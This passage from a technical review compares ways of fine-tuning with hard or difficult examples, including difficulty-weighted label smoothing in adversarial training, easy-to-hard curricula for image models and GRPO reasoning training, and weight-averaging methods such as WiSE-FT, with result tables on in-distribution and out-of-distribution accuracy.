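Training on small subsets gives stronger evidence. The table shows test accuracy after training on only 10,000 images.

| Training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, unaltered test images | Adversarial training, attacked test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 78.5% | 61.6% | 39.6% |
| Hardest 10,000 | 77.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

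Hard images were almost as useful as easy ones in ordinary training but nearly useless in adversarial training, where training on them gave robust accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing.

One reason to give hard examples less weight or softer labels is that an attack increases their gradients by a larger amount than those of easy examples. With logistic loss, the gradient is proportional to 1 − σ(z), where z is the margin. Suppose an attack reduces every margin by 1. This factor rises from 0.007 to 0.018 for an easy example whose margin drops from 5 to 4, and from 0.27 to 0.50 for a hard example whose margin drops from 1 to 0.

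Removing the hardest 10,000 images from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.2% to 84.7%. Lee and colleagues also prove that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy in a simple model. The proof assumes that hard examples contain no features that survive an attack and generalise to new images, so the experiments are better evidence.

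### Softer labels for harder examples

Removing hard images requires a cut-off, and the best one varies with the strength of the attack. Lee and colleagues avoid this choice with difficulty-proportional label smoothing. Ordinary label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with something lower, such as 0.9, and divides the rest among the other classes. Their version sets the target for each example:

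target for the correct class = 1 − (1 − λ) × difficulty

Difficulty runs from 0 for the easiest example to 1 for the hardest, and λ is the correct class's target for the hardest example. If λ is 0.7, an example halfway up the scale has a target of 0.85, and with ten classes each wrong class gets 0.017. Lee and colleagues trained normally for 90 epochs while recording difficulty on the unaltered images, then switched to the softer labels shortly before the first cut in the learning rate. Without softer labels, the network began to memorise hard images after that cut, and its robust test accuracy fell.

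Unlike a lower weight, a softer label changes the target the network is fitting as well as how fast it fits it, so its effect should last longer. The gradient on the correct class's logit is the predicted probability minus the target. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1, lowering the target from 1 to 0.85 changes the gradient only from −0.90 to −0.75, so the example still has a strong influence. Once the probability reaches 0.85, the gradient is zero and the example stops pushing the probability higher.

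The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then robust accuracy under a strong attack that can change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The uniform labels have the same average smoothing as the proportional ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.2 / 51.8 | 62.9 / 27.4 | 93.0 / 35.2 | 67.0 / 33.1 |
| Hardest 10% removed | 86.4 / 52.6 | 62.3 / 28.1 | 92.7 / 40.9 | 66.8 / 33.2 |
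| Uniform softer labels | 87.0 / 52.0 | 63.0 / 27.7 | 92.7 / 38.4 | 66.9 / 32.1 |
| Softer labels by difficulty | 87.1 / 54.0 | 63.0 / 29.3 | 92.9 / 42.0 | 66.2 / 34.8 |

Softening labels by difficulty gave the highest robust accuracy on all four datasets and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1 point. Uniform smoothing had little effect except on SVHN, so most of the benefit seems to come from directing the smoothing at hard examples. The choice of difficulty score mattered less. On CIFAR-10, C-scores, EL2N and cross-entropy loss improved robust accuracy by 0.9 to 1.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the misclassification count.

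These gains depend heavily on the strength of the attack. On SVHN, the proportional labels raised robust accuracy from 52.9% to 76.5% under a weaker attack, a gain of almost 24 points. Under the stronger attack, the gain was less than 7 points.

This is a different kind of robustness from ER, and the benefit may not carry over to natural shifts. The benefit of removing hard images shrank as the attack got weaker, and when the attack was limited to changes of at most 2 brightness levels, removal slightly lowered robust accuracy. These results give little reason to remove hard images in ordinary fine-tuning, where there is no attack.

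Softer labels are more reasonable to try because they kept accuracy on unaltered images almost unchanged. A developer who recorded difficulty scores during a control run can repeat the run with softer labels for the hard examples and compare the two runs' out-of-distribution accuracy.

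## Changing the difficulty of the data during training

A schedule changes which examples a model trains on, or how much weight each one gets, as training proceeds. Andreassen and colleagues tried several schedules on CIFAR-10 that started with the whole dataset, for high in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and then concentrated on hard examples, which raise effective robustness (ER). Each schedule either left ER unchanged or raised it while lowering ID accuracy.

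### Phasing out easy images

The networks and the number of epochs were the same as in their experiment with fixed subsets. The procedure was:

1. Rank the 50,000 training images by C-score.
2. Start training on all of them.
3. Gradually remove the easiest remaining images, until only the hardest 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 are left in the last epoch.

The networks reached high ID accuracy, but the phase-out had no visible effect on ER with any of the three final sizes. Of the schedules tested, the phase-out was the most consistent way to reach high ID accuracy while ending training on only hard images.

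The paper does not give the rate at which images dropped out. As an illustration, suppose that the number falls linearly to m images in epoch 100:

images in epoch e = 50,000 − (50,000 − m) × (e − 1) / 99

| Images left at the end (m) | Epoch 1 | Epoch 50 | Epoch 100 | Total over 100 epochs | Share of full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 25,747 | 1,000 | 2.55 million | 51% |
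| 5,000 | 50,000 | 27,727 | 5,000 | 2.75 million | 55% |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 30,202 | 10,000 | 3.00 million | 60% |

Full training uses 5 million images, counting repeats. With m = 5,000, the hardest 5,000 images make up 18% of the images used in training, compared with 10% in full training. The training set doesn't shrink to 10,000 images until epoch 89, and the last 12 epochs together contain only 90,000 images, while the network trained only on the hardest 5,000 went through 500,000.

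A linear phase-out is therefore a weak treatment, and the lack of an effect is less surprising if the actual schedule was similar. A stronger test would be to shrink the training set to the 5,000 hard images by epoch 50 and keep it there, which would give about 250,000 images of training on the hard set alone.

### Finishing on hard images

Andreassen and colleagues also tried abrupt changes. In some runs they switched among random, easy and hard sets, and in others they fine-tuned on all the data and then switched to hard images only. When a network with high ID accuracy continued training on hard images, its ER generally went up and its ID accuracy went down.

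They give no figures for these runs, so it is unclear whether out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rose or fell. If it fell, the networks became worse on both test sets even though their ER rose, which can also happen when random guesses replace some of a network's answers.

### Why the schedules may have failed

Andreassen and colleagues do not explain the failure. Several explanations are plausible, but all of them are conjectures until someone tests them.

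By the time only the hard images are left, the network may already fit both them and the easy images. Both would then have tiny gradients, so removing the easy images would barely change the updates. Example weights lose their effect in long training runs in a similar way. This explanation fits the phase-out better than the abrupt switch, where the extra training on hard images clearly did change the network.

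ID accuracy may have fallen after the switch because the network forgot the easy images. Once those images are removed, the training data no longer keeps the network's answers on similar images from changing. The hard set also contains most of the mislabelled images, which could push the network towards wrong answers on easy images.

The rise in ER may also be a measurement artifact, caused by the model losing accuracy mainly on easy images. If this explains the whole rise, no schedule of this kind can succeed, because restoring accuracy on easy images would also remove the gain in ER.

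### Testing the explanations

One experiment could separate these explanations:

1. Set aside half of the hardest 5,000 images, 250 from each class, and fine-tune on the other 47,500 until ID accuracy levels off.
2. From that checkpoint, start four runs with the same learning rate and number of updates. Train them on the 2,500 hard images already used, the 2,500 set aside, 2,500 random images already used, and an equal mix of the set-aside images and easy ones.
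3. At the start, record the training loss on each set. During the runs, record ID accuracy, OOD accuracy, and accuracy on the easiest and hardest fifths of the ID test set.

If the network had already fitted the hard images, the run on familiar ones will change little and the run on new ones will change much more. If forgetting is the problem, accuracy on easy test images will fall in the runs on hard images alone but not in the mixed run. The mixed run also tests for the measurement effect. If its ER returns to the level of the random run as soon as its accuracy on easy images recovers, the gain was probably not real.

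The published C-scores cover only the training images, so scoring the test images would require a few separate networks. A phase-out also needs a control that removes random images at the same rate, because any change could otherwise come from the smaller training set.

### Whether order matters at all

None of the later studies of schedules discussed here measured ER. Some measured OOD accuracy, but most looked only at ID accuracy.

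*When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) is the broadest study of ID accuracy, with experiments on thousands of orderings. It compares curriculum learning, which starts with easy examples, with anti-curriculum learning, which starts with hard ones. The control is a "random curriculum", in which the training set grows but the examples come in random order. On standard benchmarks, the curricula brought only marginal benefits, and random order did as well or better. Starting with easy examples did help when training time was short or the labels were noisy.

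This may be partly because ordinary shuffled training already works somewhat like an easy-to-hard curriculum. *When Do Curricula Work?* also reports that networks learn examples in a highly consistent order.

İnce and colleagues tested schedules on OOD accuracy with CFQ and COGS, ranking the examples by dataset cartography. They tried two procedures:

- Start with the first 4% of the ranking and repeatedly multiply the size of the training set by 1.9, so that it grows through 7.6%, 14% and 27% to the full dataset.
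- Divide the ranking into ten equal bins and add one bin after each tenth of training.

With both procedures, starting with the hardest examples gave better final accuracy than starting with the easiest. On COGS, when one of the three difficulty scores ranked the examples, starting with the hardest was the best option and beat training without a curriculum. On CFQ, starting with the hardest beat ordinary training when the procedure used ten bins, but no ranking was consistently best with the exponential procedure. The gains were smaller than those from training on a hard subset.

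The researchers attribute the benefit to more exposure to hard examples rather than to the order itself, and the arithmetic supports this. If each stage samples evenly from the available bins, the first bin supplies 29% of the training examples and the last bin 1%. A developer could use fixed sampling probabilities to give hard examples the same extra exposure, which would be a good control for any schedule that adds data in stages.

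These schedules reverse the phase-out by starting with hard examples and ending with the full dataset. For a pre-trained classifier, this order should protect ID accuracy better than ending with hard images. But ER normally fades during training on the full dataset, so an early gain in ER might not last.

### Returning to easy data at the end

Another option is to put the hard data in the middle. In *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, Mignacco and Mori (2025) calculated the best order for the examples in a simple model of classification. Each input has a part that determines the label and an irrelevant part, which has no random noise in easy examples and a lot in hard ones. Half the examples are easy and half are hard.

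The network has to learn the relevant part of the input and keep its weights on the irrelevant part small. Starting with hard examples was better for learning the relevant part, while starting with easy ones was better for keeping the irrelevant weights small. With a constant learning rate and no penalty on large weights, the best compromise was to train on easy examples, then hard ones, then easy ones again.

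They then tested this order on a modified CIFAR-10. They placed each image beside a second square, which was black for easy examples and random noise for hard ones. A small convolutional network, starting from random weights, trained on each of the 50,000 images exactly once:

1. Train on easy images for the first a% of the data.
2. Train on hard images for the next 50%.
3. Train on the remaining easy images for the last (50 − a)%.

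Setting a = 0 puts all the hard images first, and a = 50 puts all the easy ones first. Over 30 random initialisations, these two extremes had the highest average test error. Setting a = 35, which gives 17,500 easy images, then 25,000 hard ones, then 7,500 easy ones, did better than both.

The test set had the same mix of easy and hard images as the training set, so the result is about ID error. The comparison also lacks a run with easy and hard images shuffled together, so it doesn't show that the schedule beats ordinary training. An image beside a square of noise is hard for a different reason than an unusual or mislabelled photograph, so the result may not carry over to C-scores, and it may not carry over to fine-tuning over many epochs either.

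The best order also depended on other settings. With a strong penalty on large weights, which suppresses the irrelevant part anyway, starting with hard examples was best. When Mignacco and Mori optimised the learning rate together with the order, going from easy to hard examples was best in every setting they considered, and the error was much lower than with any constant learning rate. The best learning rate dropped sharply at the switch to hard examples.

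*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) had reached a similar conclusion. In some settings, both easy-first and hard-first training helped. Hard-first training may have helped because the model makes better use of clean, easy data when it comes last. But in the paper's theoretical model, an advantage for hard-first training was a sign of poorly chosen parameters, so it makes sense to tune the learning rate before concluding that one order is better.

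On CIFAR-10, briefly returning to the full dataset after training on the hard images might restore accuracy on easy ones. But this would probably remove any ER, since fine-tuning on the full dataset normally does.

### Adding easier versions of hard questions

The most striking OOD gains from a schedule are in language models, although much of the benefit probably comes from new data. In *Ladders of Thought*, Liu, Magelinski and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite reasoning questions into easier versions. Each rewrite replaces some of a question's facts with the conclusion that follows from them. For example, "Ann has 3 red and 4 blue marbles and gives away 2" becomes "Ann has 7 marbles and gives away 2".

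They grouped the questions by the number of steps still needed and used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a stronger model's solutions. During training, a scheduler compares each group's validation accuracy with its recent average. Groups that improve more get a higher score Q, and the scheduler samples them more often, for example in proportion to exp(Q/τ), where a lower τ favors high-scoring groups more strongly.

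They trained on GSM8K and tested on four other sets of arithmetic problems. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly at least once in five attempts.

| Model | Training | GSM8K (ID) | AddSub | ASDiv | MultiArith | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | Original questions | 31.0 | 8.3 | 26.4 | 71.1 | 19.1 |
| OPT-2.7B | Rewrites and schedule | 34.0 | 40.4 | 46.0 | 80.6 | 44.2 |
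| Pythia-2.8B | Original questions | 33.4 | 11.9 | 31.9 | 74.4 | 24.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Rewrites and schedule | 33.0 | 32.1 | 46.8 | 72.8 | 44.8 |

For Pythia-2.8B, average OOD accuracy rose by 13.5 points while ID accuracy stayed almost the same. A developer would want this result even without a testbed line for comparison. The method also greatly increased OOD accuracy for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

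However, AddSub and SVAMP mostly contain short problems, and the rewrites add short problems to the training data. The gain may therefore come from the training problems being closer in difficulty to the test problems, much as hard CIFAR-10 images may help because CIFAR-10.1 is harder. Rewriting itself also seems to matter a great deal, since adding just one level of rewrites raised average accuracy by 28 points. Using every level helped little more or made results worse.

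The gains were less reliable on questions that require combining several facts. On MuSiQue, one such dataset, accuracy rose from 14.2% to 39.2% for a 1.3-billion-parameter model but fell from 43.6% to 24.0% for OPT-2.7B.

### Moving from easy to hard tasks in GRPO

Schedules have a clearer purpose in GRPO, because a model learns nothing useful from questions it cannot yet answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar, Gui and colleagues, 2025) divided tasks into four levels, from trivial to hard, and kept a still harder set for OOD testing. The tasks included Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, and Countdown, in which the model must use arithmetic to reach a target number.

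Training only on hard tasks could make a model lose abilities it already had. Llama 3.2 3B solved 24% of the trivial Blocksworld tasks before training and none afterwards. Its accuracy on hard MATH problems fell from 24.1% to 7.5%, although it had trained on that level. The smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B also scored zero at every Blocksworld level, but it improved on MATH. Its accuracy on hard Blocksworld tasks stayed at zero when Parashar and colleagues mixed in medium and easy tasks, and rose to 21.1% when they also added trivial ones.

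They compared four schedules:

- An even mix samples all four levels equally throughout.
- A strict curriculum trains on one level at a time.
- A cosine schedule shifts the probabilities smoothly from the easiest level to the hardest.
- A Gaussian schedule moves a bell-shaped window across the levels.

With the levels numbered from 0 to 3, the Gaussian schedule puts the centre of the window at

x = 3 × (t/T)^β

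after t of T steps. It samples level k in proportion to exp(−(x − k)² / 2σ²). With β = σ = 0.5, training starts with 88% trivial and 12% easy tasks. A quarter of the way through, x is 1.5, so easy and medium tasks each make up 49% and trivial ones have nearly disappeared. At the end, 88% of the tasks are hard.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Each cell gives accuracy on hard tasks, then on the OOD tasks, in per cent.

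| Training | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 17.6 / 8.2 |
| Hard tasks only | 0.0 / 0.0 | 18.1 / 6.5 | 38.2 / 20.6 |
| Even mix | 21.1 / 2.6 | 18.1 / 9.2 | 46.3 / 25.7 |
| One level at a time | 5.8 / 0.7 | 31.5 / 12.6 | 46.7 / 25.6 |
| Cosine | 0.0 / 0.0 | 15.8 / 6.4 | 47.6 / 28.6 |
| Gaussian, best setting | 32.9 / 7.3 | 41.0 / 19.2 | 48.7 / 27.6 |

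The strict curriculum also caused forgetting. Accuracy on trivial Blocksworld tasks was 46%, compared with 98% for the even mix. The Gaussian schedule did well, but its figures are the best of three settings, chosen separately for each dataset. On Blocksworld, the other two settings scored 0.7% and 0.0% on the OOD tasks.

On MATH, the Gaussian schedule beat the even mix by 2.4 points on hard problems and 1.9 on OOD problems. These similar gains give little reason to think the model became more robust than its higher accuracy would predict. The OOD tasks also differ from the training tasks mainly in being harder.

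### Updating difficulty as the model improves

A question that is hard at the start of training may be easy later. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* tracked 1,495 GSM8K questions while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. Only 21% of the questions that began with a medium success rate, between 37.5% and 62.5%, were still in that range at the end. The overall ranking of questions by difficulty was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between start and finish.

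The researchers then tested a staged curriculum that measures difficulty again during training:

1. Sample eight answers to each question from the current model.
2. Train only on questions in the active difficulty band, starting with those that have 5 to 7 correct answers.
3. Check accuracy every 50 updates on a separate set of 128 questions. If 100 updates bring no clear improvement, return to the best checkpoint and move to the next band.
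4. Continue through bands with 4–6, 3–5, 2–4 and finally 1–3 correct answers.

The table gives average accuracy on the GSM8K test set over three runs.

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.4% |
| Easy-to-hard order fixed before training | 65.2% |
| Questions with 3–5 correct answers throughout | 64.5% |
| Staged, best checkpoint with 2–4 correct answers | 65.9% |
| Staged, after 100 updates with 1–3 correct answers | 64.1% |

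The staged curriculum beat ordinary GRPO in all three runs, by 1.5 points on average. The comparison favours ordinary GRPO, because its figure is the best test score it reached at any point in each run, while the researchers chose the staged checkpoint without using the test set. The advantage is probably real, though small. Measuring difficulty again during training improved accuracy less. In two of the three runs, the staged curriculum answered only three and five more questions correctly than the fixed order, out of 1,319.

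Moving training to the hardest band of questions lowered accuracy in every run. In the run described in most detail, accuracy on separate questions from that band also fell, from 52.2% to 45.1%, so the loss on ordinary questions didn't come with a gain on hard ones. All of these results are in-distribution.

A much larger model also did worse on ordinary problems after a switch to hard ones. Skywork AI's *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes GRPO training of a 38-billion-parameter vision-language model, first on school-level maths problems and then on competition problems. After the switch, the training reward kept rising, but accuracy on the school-level problems fell significantly. Results on some logic and physics tasks fluctuated or stopped improving. Skywork AI suspects that strategies for competition problems conflict with those needed for ordinary ones. Finishing on hard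 CIFAR-10 images similarly reduced ID accuracy in a very different kind of model.

The learning rate may have contributed. A rate of 0.00001 sped up the first stage but made training unstable on the competition problems, where the model's outputs became much more random. Mignacco and Mori's calculations also suggest using a lower rate for hard examples. A developer who wants to finish on hard examples could try lowering the learning rate when switching to them. They would also need to keep testing on ordinary examples, because accuracy on those can fall while the training reward rises.

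## Keeping robustness without choosing examples by difficulty

Averaging a fine-tuned model's weights with its pre-trained weights has kept models robust at high accuracy, which none of the difficulty schedules did. Averaging works best when the pre-trained model can already do the task, as CLIP often can. For other models, methods that limit how much fine-tuning changes the weights have given smaller gains. A hard-example schedule is worthwhile only if it beats both these methods and ordinary fine-tuning.

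### Methods that failed in 2021

Andreassen and colleagues first tried a replay buffer, which limited forgetting but preserved no extra effective robustness (ER). This held whether the network trained on 1, 10 or 100 batches of ImageNet for every batch of CIFAR-10.

They also tried keeping the final layer that predicts ImageNet's 1,000 classes, rather than starting with a random final layer as is normal when fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. They matched each CIFAR-10 class to several ImageNet classes, so that many dog breeds could count as "dog". This made no significant difference to ER at the end of fine-tuning, even when they added 100 times as many ImageNet images.

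The third attempt added a penalty on the distance from the old weights. A weak penalty slightly lowered in-distribution (ID) accuracy without raising ER, and a strong one kept the network from reaching high ID accuracy. Both the training and the penalty applied only to the final layer, so the result is weak evidence about penalising changes to a whole network.

### Stopping early or training more gently

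Stopping fine-tuning when effective robustness peaks preserves it but leaves accuracy much lower, at least for the Big Transfer networks. Choosing when to stop is harder with CLIP because out-of-distribution accuracy can fall during fine-tuning while in-distribution accuracy rises. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, raising the learning rate from 0.0000001 to 0.00003 improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy on shifted data by 8 points.

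In-distribution accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training or which learning rate to use. Two ten-epoch runs with learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003 differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. A developer who plans to stop early therefore needs a validation set with distribution shift. The researchers also varied the number of epochs and penalised distance from the zero-shot weights across the whole network, but no setting did better than weight averaging.

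### Averaging the old and new weights

The averaging method is called WiSE-FT, for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning". After ordinary fine-tuning, it calculates

new weights = (1 − α) × pre-trained weights + α × fine-tuned weights

Setting α = 0 gives the pre-trained model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than the original. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. ImageNet Sketch contains drawings of ImageNet's classes.

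| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Average, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

The averaged model beats both of the others on all six test sets. On the shifted sets, it scores 8.3 points higher than the fine-tuned model, with no loss of ID accuracy. Choosing at random between the other two models' answers for each image would give only 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifted sets, so the gain does not come from the measurement effect that raises ER in mixed classifiers.

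Measured against the published ImageNetV2 line, the zero-shot model has an effective robustness of 5.8 points, the fine-tuned model −0.1 and the averaged model 1.8. Averaging recovers about a third of the zero-shot model's effective robustness on this test set, and the averaged model's in-distribution accuracy is 10 points higher than the zero-shot model's.

The coefficient α needs little tuning. Choosing the best α separately for each column of results raised ImageNet accuracy to 87.1% and the shifted mean to 77.4%, both less than a percentage point above the results at α = 0.5. Trying other values requires no further training.

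Averaging also improved OOD performance by 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 on iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset. On CIFAR-10.1 the gain was 1.7 points, but most or all of it may come from higher ID accuracy. CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 98.6% to 99.3%, and the testbed line predicts a gain of 1.9 points on CIFAR-10.1 from that increase alone. WiSE-FT is clearly useful there, but the gain isn't evidence of extra ER on CIFAR-10.1, the test set used in the hard-example experiments.

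### Why the average can beat both models

The reason is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the final layer. The outputs are then linear in the weights that changed, so averaging the two models' weights is the same as averaging their outputs. Averaging the outputs helps if the models make different mistakes and each is more confident on the data it handles better.

Take two images and two classes, and let a positive score mean that the model prefers the correct class. The numbers are invented.

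| Image | Zero-shot score | Fine-tuned score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Sketch | 3 | −1 | 1 |

Each model gets one image wrong, but the average gets both right. The measurements for CLIP fit this pattern. The fine-tuned model had larger gaps between its top two scores on ImageNet, and the zero-shot model had larger gaps on shifted data. When the two disagreed, the average gave the zero-shot model's answer more often on every shifted set except ImageNetV2, the one most like ImageNet.

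Averaging all the layers is harder to explain because a network's output is not linear in its weights. If two networks are trained from different random weights, averaging their weights usually gives a network no better than an untrained one. Fine-tuning seems to keep the weights in a region where accuracy stays high along the straight line back to the starting point. This has been observed but not proven, so it is worth checking on each new model.

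Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, measured how weight averaging changes a fine-tuned CLIP model's internal representations. They used centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of representations are identical apart from rotation and scale. Fine-tuning reduced CLIP's similarity to its zero-shot version to 0.40. Averaging the weights of the fine-tuned and zero-shot models restored it to 0.83, while averaging their representations directly gave only 0.67, so weight averaging undid more of the internal change.

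### Models without a zero-shot classifier

WiSE-FT needs a pre-trained model that can already make predictions for the new classes. An ImageNet network with a random final layer for CIFAR-10 cannot, so there is no useful classifier to average with. The zero-shot model doesn't have to be accurate, though, since averaging still helped on the satellite and camera-trap data, where it scored below 30%.

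Mapping the old classes onto the new ones can also provide a classifier. For a large network pre-trained on Google's JFT images and mapped to ImageNet this way, averaging with α = 0.8 raised OOD accuracy by 2.2 points over fine-tuning and kept ImageNet accuracy within 0.2 points. Averaging can lower accuracy on a new task that has little in common with the old one. In the FLOW experiments, it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on new tasks by about 9 points.

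Another option is LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning), which trains only the final layer first and then fine-tunes the whole network. This reduces the distortion that a random final layer causes in the layers below. CLIP's zero-shot classifier already provides a sensible final layer, so LP-FT should help less with CLIP.

Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared several methods in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images. They fine-tuned it on the photographs in DomainNet, which contains 345 kinds of object in several styles, and tested it on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art.

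| Method | Photographs (ID) | Mean of four other styles (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.0% | 34.5% |
| Final layer only | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Penalty on distance from the old weights | 81.5% | 36.2% |
| LP-FT | 82.9% | 36.8% |
| TPGM, a learned distance limit for each layer | 82.7% | 36.9% |
| FTP, a faster version of TPGM | 82.2% | 37.6% |
| DiGraP, gradient projection | 82.2% | 38.0% |

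DiGraP, the paper's own method, raised OOD accuracy by 3.5 points without lowering ID accuracy. LP-FT achieved two thirds of that gain, had the highest ID accuracy, and is much simpler. The distance penalty also helped somewhat, whereas the final-layer penalty in the 2021 experiments did not. These gains are all small compared with the gap of more than 40 points between photographs and the other styles.

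DiGraP works on the gradient g of the ordinary loss. Let d be the current weights minus the pre-trained ones. If g · d is negative, an ordinary step would move the weights further from their starting point, so the method removes part of the gradient:

new gradient = g − ω × (g · d / ‖d‖²) × d

For example, if d = (1, 0) and g = (−2, 1), then g · d = −2. With ω = 1, the new gradient is (0, 1), and the step no longer moves the first weight further from its old value. With ω = 0.5, the new gradient is (−1, 1), and the first weight moves half as far away as it would have. If g · d is zero or positive, the gradient stays the same. The method learns ω during training, starting from zero so that the model can adapt freely at first. In effect, the method is a distance penalty whose strength varies by layer and by step.

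Restricting training to too small a part of the network can also lower OOD accuracy. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tested seven fine-tuning strategies on a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. On DomainNet, peak OOD accuracy averaged 73% with full fine-tuning and 61% when they trained only the final layer. The other five strategies, which train a small number of parameters inside the network, did about as well as full fine-tuning.

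Li and colleagues also found that out-of-distribution accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy and then levelled off, and concluded that the two do not conflict. They did not calculate effective robustness, so this result doesn't rule out that it faded.

### Newer methods for CLIP

*The Geometry of Robustness* introduces GRACE, which adds two terms to the loss. One shifts the weights in harmful directions and trains the model to perform well despite the change, which favours flat solutions, where small weight changes do little damage. The other keeps an image's representation stable when the weights or pixels change. The table compares GRACE with other methods on a small CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. FLYP continues training both the image and text parts of CLIP with CLIP's original objective.

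| Method | ImageNet (ID) | Mean of ImageNetV2, Sketch and R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.4% | 55.6% | 32.7% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9% | 56.0% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| WiSE-FT | 70.2% | 56.1% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| FLYP | 72.2% | 56.3% | 30.1% | 0.0% |
| TPGM | 74.1% | 56.9% | 32.4% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 74.2% | 54.4% | 20.0% | 25.4% |

GRACE is the only one of these methods that resists deliberate attacks, but it has the lowest accuracy on natural shifts. The abstract of *The Geometry of Robustness* gives GRACE's OOD accuracy as 57.0%, which is the mean of 54.4% and 59.6%. The 59.6% is its average on eight unrelated datasets, including ones of flowers and cars. TPGM looks like the best choice for natural shifts. It gains almost 10 points over ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet-A and loses less than 1 point on ImageNet.

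WiSE-FT did much worse in this comparison than with the large CLIP model, losing almost 5 points of in-distribution accuracy. A different α might have recovered some of this. Measured against the published line, its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 3.6 points, compared with 1.1 for ordinary fine-tuning, but its actual accuracy there was 2.7 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning's.

Morelli and colleagues instead limit changes to the model's representations. They first train a sparse autoencoder on the zero-shot model's representations. This small network breaks each representation into a few active features from a large set. During fine-tuning, their method (SAE-FT) penalises the activation of features that were inactive in the zero-shot model for the same image. They report that it matches or exceeds the best existing methods on ImageNet and its shifted versions. But they found that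 a plain penalty on the squared change in the representation recovers most of the robustness. That version takes a few lines of code and needs no autoencoder, so it makes sense to try it first.

*Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Kang and Ryu, 2026) presents the most recent method, which alters training images and adds a description of each alteration to the matching text. It also treats all images of a class as matches for that class's text. Oh and colleagues report that their method had the best combination of ID and OOD accuracy among those they compared on ImageNet. Several older methods lost robustness with longer training, while theirs continued to improve. Any comparison with a hard-example schedule should therefore give both methods the same number of updates and test more than one training length.

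### Small fine-tuning datasets

Most of these results come from fine-tuning on large datasets. In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on one shifted version of ImageNet at a time and tested them on the others, but many of these versions are small. All the models in the table had already trained on ImageNet, so they had a usable classifier before fine-tuning. The table shows the average change in OOD accuracy after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

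| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Vision transformer, OpenAI's CLIP data | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +1.3 | −38.0 | −5.2 |
| Final layer only | +0.7 | −2.0 | −11.2 |
| LoRA (small added matrices) | +0.9 | −3.6 | – |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −36.9 | −5.1 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | −18.1 | +1.2 |
| Average of four models | +3.9 | −16.0 | −0.5 |

The last row shows results for averaging the pre-trained weights with those from ordinary fine-tuning and from two methods designed to reduce forgetting. Weight averaging worked well for both ImageNet models, so it doesn't require CLIP. It halved the damage to the CLIP model, but the remaining damage was severe. Training only the final layer or using LoRA did much less damage to that model, although training only the final layer tended to give lower accuracy on the new dataset.

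Hwang and colleagues traced the collapse largely to the size of the fine-tuning dataset. When they fine-tuned another CLIP model on smaller and smaller subsets of ImageNet, both ID and OOD accuracy fell sharply, and changing the learning rate or number of epochs did not prevent the drop. In the main benchmark, accuracy dropped early in training, so early stopping may not help unless training stops almost immediately.

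This particularly affects hard-example selection, because selection shrinks the dataset. A CLIP model fine-tuned on the hardest tenth of the examples could lose robustness simply because it was trained on too few images, so the random-subset control is especially important.

### Combining averaging with hard examples

None of the studies discussed here combined weight averaging with training on hard examples. Averaging might be more useful after such training, because a network trained on hard images may make different mistakes from the zero-shot model. But training on hard ImageNet images greatly reduced OOD accuracy in the vision-language experiments by Lu and colleagues, and averaging might recover only part of that loss.

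The comparison would need only three fine-tuning runs per seed:

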